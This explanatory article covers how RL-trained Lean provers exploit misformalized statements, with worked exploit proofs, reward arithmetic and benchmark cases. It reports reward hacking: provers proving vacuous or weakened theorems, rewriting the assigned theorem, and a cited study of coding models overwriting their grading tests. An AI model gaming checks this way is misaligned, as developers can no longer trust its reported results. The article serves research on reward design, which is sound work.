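# How theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning exploit wrong formal statements

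## What does a proof checker check, and how does its verdict become a training reward?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for software to check every step of a proof. Most recent work on machine theorem proving uses a proof assistant called Lean. A neural theorem prover, or prover, is a language model that writes proofs in such a language. Provers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward, because the checker can grade each attempt without a human. But the checker grades a proof against a formal statement, which is a theorem written in Lean's language together with the definitions it uses. That statement may differ from the intended problem.

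### A small theorem

The theorem below adapts an example from Lean's own tutorial text.

```lean
theorem both (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact hB
  · exact hA
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `A` and `B` stand for arbitrary propositions, `hA` is the hypothesis that A holds, and `hB` that B holds. The conclusion, "B and A", follows the last colon before `:=`. The proof comes after `by`, and its lines are tactics, small programs that change the list of goals left to prove. `constructor` splits "B and A" into two goals, and each `exact` closes one of them with the matching hypothesis. Statements in real mathematics also use definitions, such as those of a prime or a matrix inverse, and most of these come from Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library.

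The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Here the term is the pair of `hB` and `hA`. Lean's kernel, the part of the system that users have to trust, then checks the term against the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users don't have to trust the tactics, however complicated, because the tactics must end by producing a proof in the kernel's language. The same holds for a neural network that writes the tactics, since the kernel checks only the resulting term.

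A Lean user who cannot finish a step of a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Kyle Miller explained in a thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that `sorry` invokes a special axiom from which anything follows, and that users treat it as an unfinished proof only by convention. The file still compiles, with a warning, and a command that lists a theorem's axioms shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`. A training pipeline therefore has to reject such proofs explicitly. Users also end a statement with `:= by sorry` when they want to write it down without proving it, and Lean can then confirm that the statement is at least well formed.

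### Valid proof, wrong theorem

Suppose the little theorem was meant to say "B and A" but someone typed "B or A". Lean would still accept a proof of that weaker claim, and the proof would be shorter. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest uses a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel or an independent checker, and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. Even then, one of the remaining assumptions the manual lists is that the trusted statement contains no human error. To rule out such an error, someone has to read the statement and every definition it refers to.

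A formal statement is faithful if it has the same mathematical meaning as its informal source. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean, uses the same definition. A statement that compiles but isn't faithful is a misformalization.

Misformalizations can be hard to see. One textbook exercise in the benchmark from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) claims that a nonempty set of real square matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis and lacks the identity, so the formal statement is false although the exercise, read as intended, is true. Three human reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness 10, 5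 and 2 out of 10. Another translation from the same benchmark also compiled, although it replaced a condition about every loop in a region with one that never mentions the loop and that a constant path satisfies automatically.

### Where millions of statements come from

In chess or Go, every game starts from the same position, and self-play produces the rest of the training material. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that theorem proving has no such universal starting point. A prover that learns by trial and error therefore needs a large and varied stock of formal statements, and people have not written enough of them. Mathlib, built over years of collective work, holds about 283,000 theorems, according to a 2026 university course, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. To train AlphaProof, the Google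 DeepMind prover in that 2025 paper, Hubert and colleagues had about 3,500 problems that humans had formalized, compared with roughly a million in ordinary language.

An autoformalizer is a model that translates informal problems into formal statements. The AlphaProof team built theirs from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. The team then had the model produce new translations of problems that already had an expert version, and kept those that a small AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the expert's. This eventually gave them about 70,000 training examples. The finished autoformalizer turned the million informal problems into around 80 million formal statements, with several different translations of each problem. Other groups work the same way on a smaller scale. For *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang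 and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.52 million formal statements. Their own autoformalizer wrote about 890,000 of these from two collections of informal problems, and they then ran the translations through the Lean compiler.

A formal statement must compile, but compiling shows only that it is grammatical and that its parts fit together. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a formalization pipeline that, during development, counted an output as a success if the file compiled. In the first run, all five outputs were empty files. The developers then required at least one substantive declaration, and the pipeline produced a definition that set the notion of a congruent number equal to `True`. Three more failures followed, and each passed the check added to prevent the previous one.

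Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured the same gap on 227 university-level statements from four textbooks. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language-model judges both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Their strongest system in the main comparison was an agent that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were acceptable for only 57.7%. The judges were sometimes too harsh, so three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected. A majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong, which is more than a quarter of the translations that compiled.

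The researchers tested every combination of the agent's tools and found that access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average. Of that gain, 22.1 points were translations that failed the faithfulness test. No training took place in this experiment. The agent kept editing until Lean reported no errors, and some of the edits changed the theorem.

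Autoformalizers' error rates depend heavily on the model. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. One of the two judges from the main test accepted 83% for each model, and a closer review, also run by language models, found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations this judge rejected. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so the true error rate could be higher. Still, these models seem to misformalize textbook material much less often than the autoformalizers that supplied the provers of 2024 and 2025. A panel of Lean experts checked a single final translation by AlphaProof's autoformalizer for each of 50 representative Olympiad problems, and judged 60% of them correct overall but only a third of those in combinatorics.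 Olympiad problems are hard, and its accuracy may well have been higher on the easier part of its million source problems.

### The training loop

Once there is a stock of formal statements, the training loop is short. For example, in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained an open prover of the same name in two stages, one of which was reinforcement learning. Each round of that stage draws 256 formal statements, and the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each. Lean checks all 8,192 proofs. A proof that Lean verifies earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make proofs with higher rewards more probable, and the next round begins with the adjusted model.

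That 1 or 0 is the checker reward. Early in training, Ren and colleagues also used a second reward, which penalized proofs that left out the intermediate steps the model had planned. Neither reward depends on whether the formal statement matches the problem it came from. Leanabell-Prover differs only in giving failed attempts a negative reward.

This method of comparing attempts is a form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model's probabilities of writing one thing or another. The method directly raises the probabilities of attempts that did better than others on the same statement and lowers those of attempts that did worse.

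Expert iteration is cruder, and the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used it in their first stage. In each round, the current best prover tries the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved. The developers add the proofs that Lean accepts to a collection of worked examples, then fine-tune a model on the enlarged collection, which means training it to reproduce the examples. The improved model starts the next round. The model learns nothing from failed attempts, because they never enter the collection. An accepted proof of a misformalization enters like any other accepted proof, so the model is trained to reproduce it too.

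### AlphaProof, 2024

The best-known early example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that summer's Olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, enough for a silver medallist's score. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the autoformalizer's mistakes could affect only what AlphaProof had learned beforehand.

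Google DeepMind described a training loop with two networks. A formalizer turned informal problems into formal ones, and a solver searched for a proof or disproof of each. Every proof that Lean verified went back into training, which made the solver better at harder problems. The loop ran for weeks and covered millions of problems. During the contest, the team ran the same loop on the system's own variations of the contest problems.

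According to the later paper by Hubert and colleagues, a scheduler chose a statement and decided at random whether the solver should prove it or prove its negation. The reward was minus one for every tactic, so shorter proofs scored better, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a reward of 1 or 0. The developers discarded failed attempts and trained the network on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. In this respect, AlphaProof is closer to expert iteration than to a method that also learns from failures.

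Trying to disprove statements lets AlphaProof learn from false ones. If the matrix exercise with its odd inverses had been in the training set, AlphaProof could have disproved it and learned from the disproof, and the scheduler would not have returned to it. Hubert and colleagues argue that every translated statement is a valid training problem, whether or not it matches the source. This is plausible as a claim about learning to work in Lean. AlphaProof's results on held-out problems formalized by people kept rising through the main training phase, so the wrong translations did not stop it from learning. But disproof catches only false statements. A misformalization that is true for a trivial reason has a valid proof, and that proof joins the training data. The scheduler limited how often such proofs recurred by giving lower priority to statements that the solver proved repeatedly.

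AlphaProof has since become one tool inside a larger DeepMind research agent, the subject of *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026).

### The benchmarks

Developers compare provers by their pass rate, which is either the share of attempts that produce an accepted proof or the share of problems for which the prover finds an accepted proof within a fixed number of attempts. The second measure depends a good deal on how many attempts are allowed. On one benchmark, Ren and colleagues report 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192.

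That benchmark is the test half of miniF2F, a set of 488 formal statements, mostly at the level of high-school competitions. They come from contests such as the AIME, the AMC and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and from the MATH collection of exercises. PutnamBench is harder, with problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The version DeepSeek used has 658 problems. ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, has 325 formalized problems, including 15 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

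All three benchmarks score a prover by the proof checker's verdict, which is also the reward in training. Even a formal statement written by a person may not match the original problem. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F before testing AlphaProof on it, because some of its statements could be disproved and others had hypotheses that contradicted one another.

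## How does a wrong formal statement become easy to prove?

Researchers usually sort misformalizations by what went wrong in the translation. *FormalRx* (2026), for example, has separate classes for missing positivity conditions and wrong bounds, and *CriticLean* (2025) has classes for variables of the wrong type and invented assumptions. But a mistake's effect on training depends on whether it made the theorem easier to prove, harder or impossible.

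A theorem has the form "if H, then C", where H stands for all the hypotheses and C for the conclusion. Suppose a translator writes H′ and C′ instead. If H′ implies H, and C implies C′, then the written theorem follows from the intended one, because it assumes at least as much and concludes at most as much. In the extreme case, H′ contradicts itself or C′ holds for everything, and the proof takes a line or two. If the translator instead assumes less or concludes more, the theorem becomes harder to prove and is often false.

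### Contradictory assumptions

Many of the known examples come from ProverBench, which DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, worried at once that many of its statements would turn out to be impossible or trivially true. Other Lean users started looking, and Alex Meiburg posted an item about a linear map T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

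```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3

theorem T_expression (x y : ℤ) : T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := by
  sorry
```

The arrow `→+` marks a map that preserves addition, and an `axiom` is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. The original problem is about one particular map. But `variable` introduces an arbitrary one, so Lean takes each axiom as a claim about every such map. One of these maps sends every pair to 0, and for that map `T10` claims that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser replied with the proof:

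```lean
lemma oops : False := by
  cases T10 0
```

Here `T10 0` applies that axiom to the zero map, and `cases` closes the goal because 0 = 3 is impossible. Anything follows from `False`, so `oops.elim` can prove `T_expression` or any other statement. A rule against extra axioms wouldn't distinguish this trick from a legitimate proof of the lemma, which also has to use `T10`.

Meiburg estimated that roughly a third of ProverBench's items used axioms. Not all of these are exploitable. Thomas Zhu noticed that some came from multi-part problems, where the item for part (b) takes the result of part (a) as an axiom, which is harmless if part (a) is true and correctly stated. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman later ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks for *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) and counted 199 axiom warnings in ProverBench's 325 items. One item can trigger several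 warnings, so the count is compatible with Meiburg's estimate. Rute suspected that DeepSeek's prover had "solved" some of the contradictory items and so raised its score, but nobody in the thread produced such a proof for a ProverBench item.

Contradictions also arise without axioms. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerns an infinite word with minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and no word satisfies the assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction without using any combinatorics. In another of their examples, the original problem has n increasing numbers and sets the next one equal to the first. The Lean version makes the whole sequence increasing, including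 that last term, which would then have to be both equal to the first and greater than it.

### Arithmetic that differs from the textbook

A Lean function must return a value for every input, even where a textbook leaves the function undefined. Mathlib therefore sets x/0 to 0 and the square root of a negative real number to 0. On natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero and division rounds down, so Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* gives 5 − 10 = 0 and 10 / 4 = 2. Lean also treats a bare numeral as a natural number unless the context indicates another type. Henrik Böving explained in a Zulip Chat Archive thread that if subtraction didn't stop at zero, every subtraction would require a proof that the result isn't negative, which would make a lot of ordinary work tedious. Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, collected these conventions in a guide, partly because Rute had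 asked for one that would spare AI researchers embarrassment.

The conventions cause trouble when a translator copies a formula symbol by symbol. One problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the expression t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2. If t is a natural number, however, 12t exceeds t² on all six days, the subtraction gives 0, and the expression is always 180. Suppose the translator makes the equation a hypothesis:

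```lean
theorem day (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6)
    (h : t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160) : t = 2 := by
  omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on integers and natural numbers, can close this goal without solving the quadratic, because 180 plus a natural number is never 160. It would prove `t = 5` just as quickly. The actual item instead states that the equation holds *if and only if* t = 2. The same slip makes this version false, since the expression is 180 on day 2, so it can't be proved. In mathd_algebra_275, a miniF2F problem, an exponent of 1/4 rounds down to 0, which also makes the statement trivial to prove.

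Division by zero can also turn a false claim into a provable one. No real number has 0 as its reciprocal, but Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The convention can also make a proof harder. In Rute's thread, Deming Xu described a miniF2F equation with nested fractions that he couldn't get DeepSeek's model to solve. The theorem is still true, but the usual tactic for clearing fractions needs nonzero denominators. Xu eventually found a proof that splits into cases.

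### A dropped or mistyped condition

In February 2022, OpenAI presented a prover for olympiad problems. OpenAI had trained it by expert iteration, according to the extracts in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, pointed out the same day that one of the showcased theorems, mathd_train_algebra_217, contained a typo. The hypothesis `∀ x, f x = b * x + a` should have been about a second function, g. A simplified theorem shows what such a slip can do:

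```lean
theorem typo (a b : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = a * x + b)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, f x = b * x + a) : a = b := by
  linarith [h₀ 0, h₁ 0]
```

Because f appears in both places, setting x = 0 gives b = a. If the theorem also assumed a ≠ b, it would be vacuous. If `h₁` were about g instead, a and b would not have to be equal.

Bailey called it a minor typo. Stanislas Polu of OpenAI disagreed, saying the typo had made trivial a problem that was supposed to be somewhat challenging, although the model's proof was valid for the theorem as written. OpenAI kept the example and added a footnote. Student contractors had written these statements, and Polu said this wasn't the first such mistake.

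The effect of a dropped condition is harder to predict than the effect of a typo. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, but leaving out a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, because it then covers more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that leaving content out typically makes a problem easier, which is right for the conclusion but not for hypotheses. One CombiBench problem asks for a proof that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 midpoints between them. The first Lean version is false because it doesn't require the points to be different, and if they all coincide there is only one midpoint. Sometimes the omission makes no difference. The Lean version of a linear algebra exercise from the ProofNet benchmark omits the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. The result is still true in any dimension because Lean includes the axiom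 of choice, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the assumption essential.

A condition that goes missing *inside* a hypothesis has the opposite effect, because the hypothesis then claims more. In an item from the FormalMath benchmark, a sequence has the property that for every positive n, the terms whose indices divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and one line is then enough to prove it:

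```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  exact absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, the right-hand side is 1, and the hypothesis is contradictory. The intended problem requires a real argument in number theory. An invented assumption can have the same effect. *CriticLean* gives the example of a specific numerical value that was absent from the original problem.

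### A weakened conclusion

"Infinitely many" is easy to get wrong in Lean. The following theorem has an ambitious name and a very short proof:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨2, Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The statement requires a prime p for every n, but p can be the same each time, so p = 2 always works. A correct version would also require p > n.

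ProverBench has an item with this flaw. The informal problem claims that every real number α has infinitely many fractions p/q, with p and q positive integers, that lie within 1/q² of it. Niels Voss noticed in Rute's thread that the Lean version lets a prover use the same pair repeatedly. For any α of at least 0, the whole-number part of α over 1 is always close enough. Voss also found that the informal problem wrongly allows α to be negative. If α is −2, for example, every nonnegative fraction is at least 2 away, but 1/q² is never more than 1. The item as posted is therefore false, so no prover could have exploited the repeated pair. Fixing only the error about negative numbers would have made the item trivial to prove.

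A textbook exercise in ProofNet asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p. The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup then contains only the identity element and is automatically normal.

Some translations leave out part of the task. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality. *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025) criticizes the benchmark's version of a 1962 problem that asks for all solutions of an inequality. The formal statement gives the answer, an interval, and the prover only has to show that every solution lies in it. A prover that succeeds on such items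 may well have done legitimate mathematics, but it has proved less than the problem asked for.

### Undeclared variables

By default, Lean may add an undeclared name to a statement as a hidden parameter. This feature, autoImplicit, saves typing, but it also lets a statement compile despite a translator's mistake. The theorem then has to hold for every possible value of the hidden parameter. One ProverBench item is about the derivative of eˣ at x = e but never defines e, so e can be any real number. Meiburg observed that the theorem is still correct "by accident", because the formula holds everywhere.

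Another item claims that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ when all the variables are positive integers. A hypothesis names the sum z, but that name is valid only inside the hypothesis, so the z in the conclusion is a new, arbitrary number. Voss refuted the statement by setting z to 3 and the other five variables to 1, since 4 − 1 divides 3. Constants of integration cause the same problem. As *FormalRx* points out, Lean has no notation for an indefinite integral, so the integral in a translated "+ C" formula is a single number, which can't equal an expression that changes with C.

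All these slips made the theorem claim more. In an assumption, the same feature helps the prover:

```lean
axiom c_value : c = (3 : ℕ)

theorem absurdity : False := by
  have h : (0 : ℕ) = 3 := c_value
  omega
```

`c` is undeclared, so it stands for an arbitrary natural number, and the axiom states that every natural number equals 3. The item about the map T has the same fault, but its arbitrary object came from a `variable` line.

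### Only mistakes in the easy direction earn a reward

Voss's third ProverBench example concerns the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. The informal problem gives the remainder on division by p for primes that leave remainder 3 or 1 when divided by 4. The Lean version, slightly condensed, reads:

```lean
theorem prime_remainder_theorem (p : ℕ) (hp : Prime p) :
    let N := (range (p - 1)).prod (fun k => k ^ 2 + 1)
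    N % p = if p % 4 = 3 then 4 else 0 := by
  sorry
```

The translation doesn't treat p = 2 separately, so that case falls under `else`, where the product is 1 and the remainder is 1, not 0. Excluding 2 wouldn't fix the item, because `range` starts at 0 and stops before p − 1, so the product has the wrong factors. For p = 7, the product leaves a remainder of 2 instead of 4. The hypotheses are consistent and the conclusion fails, so the theorem has no proof. Voss first looked at three consecutive items, and all three were wrong.

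A prover can work on an unprovable statement indefinitely without earning any reward, unless it finds a bug in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B on 20 unprovable benchmark items, and, as one would expect, neither model solved any.

What a failure does to the model depends on the training method. In expert iteration it does nothing. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that learns in this style from the proofs its search has found, after a filter for nontriviality. Leanabell-Prover, the prover by Zhang and colleagues that learns from groups of 32 attempts at one statement, uses this formula for the weight of each attempt:

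weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 32 attempts fail in the same way, every reward equals the average and the statement has no effect on the model. If the statement has a flaw that makes it easy to prove, and 4 of the 32 attempts use it, the rewards differ. With rewards of 1 and 0, each success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so the update makes the exploit more likely. Once every attempt succeeds, the weights are zero again.

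Before training, some developers also remove statements that the model seems unable to prove. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports training only on machine-translated statements that the starting model could prove in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. This excludes every false statement and any that are trivially easy for the model. It doesn't exclude a misformalization with a loophole that the model finds in, for example, a quarter of its attempts.

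Even if a translator's mistakes made statements easier and harder equally often, the prover would learn only from the mistakes that made them easier. Mistakes that make a statement false use up computing time but have no other effect.

The exception is a system that, like AlphaProof, also learns from disproofs. It could learn from the statement about primes by refuting it with p = 2. Disproofs are also useful outside training. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures. AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and the paper reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals misformalizations. The project has fixed 291 so far.

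Rewarding disproofs doesn't catch statements that are vacuous or too weak, because they are true as written. Contradictory axioms are worse because they allow proofs of both a statement and its negation, as `oops` does for the lemma in the item about T.

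## Why would training favour proofs of wrong statements?

Flawed statements can distort a prover's results through selection, even if the prover never learns anything about flaws. If they are easier to prove than the faithful ones, simple arithmetic means they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the pool. Training may also teach the prover to look for flaws, for instance by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses before attempting any mathematics. This learning is harder to establish than selection because it depends on the model, the pool and the training method.

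### Selection

Let m be the share of the pool that is unfaithful, u the prover's success rate on unfaithful statements, and f its success rate on faithful ones. If the prover attempts every statement equally often, a fraction m·u of all attempts end in an accepted proof of an unfaithful statement, and a fraction (1 − m)·f end in an accepted proof of a faithful one. So, among accepted proofs:

unfaithful share = m·u / (m·u + (1 − m)·f)

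The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Unfaithful share of pool (m) | Success on unfaithful (u) | Success on faithful (f) | Headline success rate | Unfaithful share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% | 67% |
| 20% | 40% | 1% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 42% | 5% |

In the first row, a developer sees a 12% success rate, but two thirds of the successes are proofs of wrong statements. The pool has one unfaithful statement for every four faithful ones, and the prover is eight times as successful on the unfaithful ones, so the accepted proofs split two to one. For a given pool, this split depends only on the ratio u/f. Harder source problems lower f, but they need not affect u much, because contradictory hypotheses are about as easy to exploit in an open problem as in a school exercise. The share of accepted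 proofs that come from wrong statements therefore grows as the source problems get harder.

The value of u is an average over all the unfaithful statements, including those that are false and have no proof. If an autoformalizer's mistakes mostly make theorems false, u can be lower than f, as in the last row, and unfaithful statements then make up a smaller share of the accepted proofs than of the pool. The unfaithful share is only an upper limit on the share of statement exploits, because the prover still has to do the mathematics when a translation omits a harmless assumption, as in the linear algebra exercise about finite dimension.

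Developers sometimes apply this selection to the training pool. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a Lean prover mainly on statements from Lean Workbook, which contains about 140,000 problems machine-translated into Lean. Unsolvable problems would have taught the model nothing, so they kept about 10,000 that another group had already solved in a search that used a great deal of compute. If flawed statements were easier to solve than faithful ones, they make up a larger share of the 10,000 than of the 140,000. The 200 theorems held back for validation came from the same selected pool, so the validation set has the same bias as the training set. The paper calls formal mathematics "immune to spurious solutions", which is true only to the extent that the statements are faithful.

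Training changes u and f. In the first row of the table, suppose that f rises from 5% to 20% and u from 40% to 50%. The unfaithful share falls from 67% to 38%, although the prover now proves more wrong statements than before. With a fixed pool, the share rises only if u grows proportionally faster than f. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the general version of this question for models rewarded by an automatic checker. It shows that average reward can keep rising while the "hacked share" of accepted answers rises or falls. The model gives fewer correct answers only when the shift towards wrong ones outweighs the overall growth in acceptance. For a prover with a fixed pool, that would mean getting worse at faithful statements. This didn't happen to AlphaProof, whose results on problems formalized by people kept rising.

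### One success in eight

The learning question turns on what the update does with an exploit once the prover has found one. The usual algorithm for comparing attempts at the same statement is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its name for an attempt's weight is the "advantage". With rewards of 1 and 0, and a fraction p of the group successful, the formula for the weight simplifies to √((1 − p)/p) for each success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each failure. For groups of eight, this gives:

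| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If a statement has contradictory hypotheses and the prover uses the contradiction in one attempt out of eight, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65. The other seven may contain sensible mathematics aimed at the intended theorem, but the update makes them all slightly less likely. Once the prover uses the contradiction in seven attempts out of eight, each exploit gets only +0.38, and the one attempt that still tries the intended theorem gets −2.65. When all eight succeed, GRPO stops updating on that statement but doesn't undo the exploit. If the faithful problems in a batch are all too hard for the prover, the whole update comes from flawed statements.

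The prover has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. If the prover has a 1% chance of finding it per attempt, a group of 8 attempts contains a success about 8% of the time and a group of 32 about 28% of the time. Larger groups help a prover discover obscure flaws as much as they help it discover hard proofs.

He and colleagues found that GRPO reinforces rare successes less than its formula suggests. They took the first 800 problems of a training run, ranked the 32 attempts at each by their probability under the starting model, and checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end. Correct proofs near the bottom of the ranking almost never had. He and colleagues call this "rank bias" and suspect that the optimizer causes it, since nothing in the objective favours probable proofs. An exploit that is very improbable under the model might therefore receive a large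 advantage but become little more probable through training.

Short exploits probably suffer less from this bias. A proof's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time, so a one-line proof tends to rank above a long one. The work by He and colleagues used proofs of at most 512 tokens and leaves open whether newer provers, which reason at length before answering, behave the same way. Their remedy reduces the reward for a group's more probable correct proofs by up to a quarter. With a second optimization step per batch, the prover solved 8,065 of 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. The adjustment favours any rare proof that Lean accepts, including a rare exploit.

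### Filtering by pass rate

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* keeps only statements that the starting model proves in an eighth to a half of its attempts. This filter left about 3,800 statements for one starting model and 1,700 for the other.

The selection formula also describes this filter if u and f stand for the shares of unfaithful and faithful statements that survive it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 translated problems are unfaithful, and 30 of those have a flaw that the model finds at the right rate to pass the filter. If most of the faithful problems are too hard and only 40 survive, the unfaithful share rises from 20% to 43%. If 320 survive, it falls to 9%. Filtering can therefore raise or lower the share of unfaithful statements, depending again on how hard the faithful problems are.

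### Expert iteration keeps the proofs

Expert iteration gives no extra weight to a rare exploit, but unlike GRPO, it doesn't automatically stop reinforcing one. Accepted proofs stay in the training data unless someone removes them, so the selection formula describes the training text itself.

A few examples of cheating in the fine-tuning data may make cheating during reinforcement learning more harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one of them, coding models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance only levelled off. These are small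 numbers from a different task, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and similar provers also go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

### Training the source of statements

A fixed pool limits the damage, because the number of flawed statements can't grow. That limit disappears when developers also train the model that supplies the problems. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, do this with a "statement fuser", which combines two informal problems into a harder one. An autoformalizer translates the result, Lean confirms that it compiles, and the prover makes 16 attempts. If p is the share of attempts that succeed and c the share in which the prover altered the statement, the fuser's reward is:

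(1 − p)·(1 − c), or 0 if no attempt succeeds

The prover trains only on statements with a pass rate above 0 and no higher than 0.5.

This reward discourages the most obvious kinds of degenerate problem. A trivial statement has p close to 1 and gets almost no reward, and an unprovable one gets none. But a statement with an obscure flaw that the prover finds once in 16 attempts gets a reward of 15/16, if the prover doesn't change the statement. The reward doesn't depend on whether the translation matches the fused problem. The fused problem could itself be faulty, since merging the conditions of two problems can easily produce a contradiction. The fuser is instructed to write a solvable problem, but the only test of that is whether the prover succeeds.

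Wang and colleagues tested whether the problems became harder. The original prover's success rate on newly fused statements fell from 29% to 8% over five rounds, while the trained prover's rate settled at around 21%. They conclude that the fuser writes harder problems and the prover improves to match. A growing supply of flaws that only the trained prover had learned to exploit would produce the same pattern. The prover also improved outside its own pool, but only slightly. Its score on miniF2F rose from 77.9% to 80.3%, a gain of six problems out of 244.

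The experiment gives clearer evidence that provers learn to change the statement when doing so can earn reward. Provers that reason at length sometimes rewrite the theorem in their answer and prove the new version. Wang and colleagues halve the reward for this instead of forbidding it, because they want to preserve the prover's habit of correcting itself. When they removed the penalties for both models, the share of statements that the prover altered at least once in 16 attempts rose from 43% to 74% within a few rounds. With the penalties, it stayed below 40%. A pipeline that compares the finished theorem with the assigned one would give these attempts no reward, but it wouldn't help if the assigned theorem was already wrong.

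STP, an earlier system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, trains a model to propose conjectures. According to Wang and colleagues, it learns from the prover's feedback through expert iteration and generates 75,000 conjectures per round. These conjectures aren't translated from informal statements, so they can't misrepresent one, but they can still be vacuous or trivial. If a conjecturer were rewarded for every statement its prover could prove, it could do very well by proposing statements with contradictory hypotheses. Such a system needs some reward for difficulty, but the fuser shows that rewarding difficulty alone doesn't exclude obscure flaws.

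### Goodhart's law, with and without an exact checker

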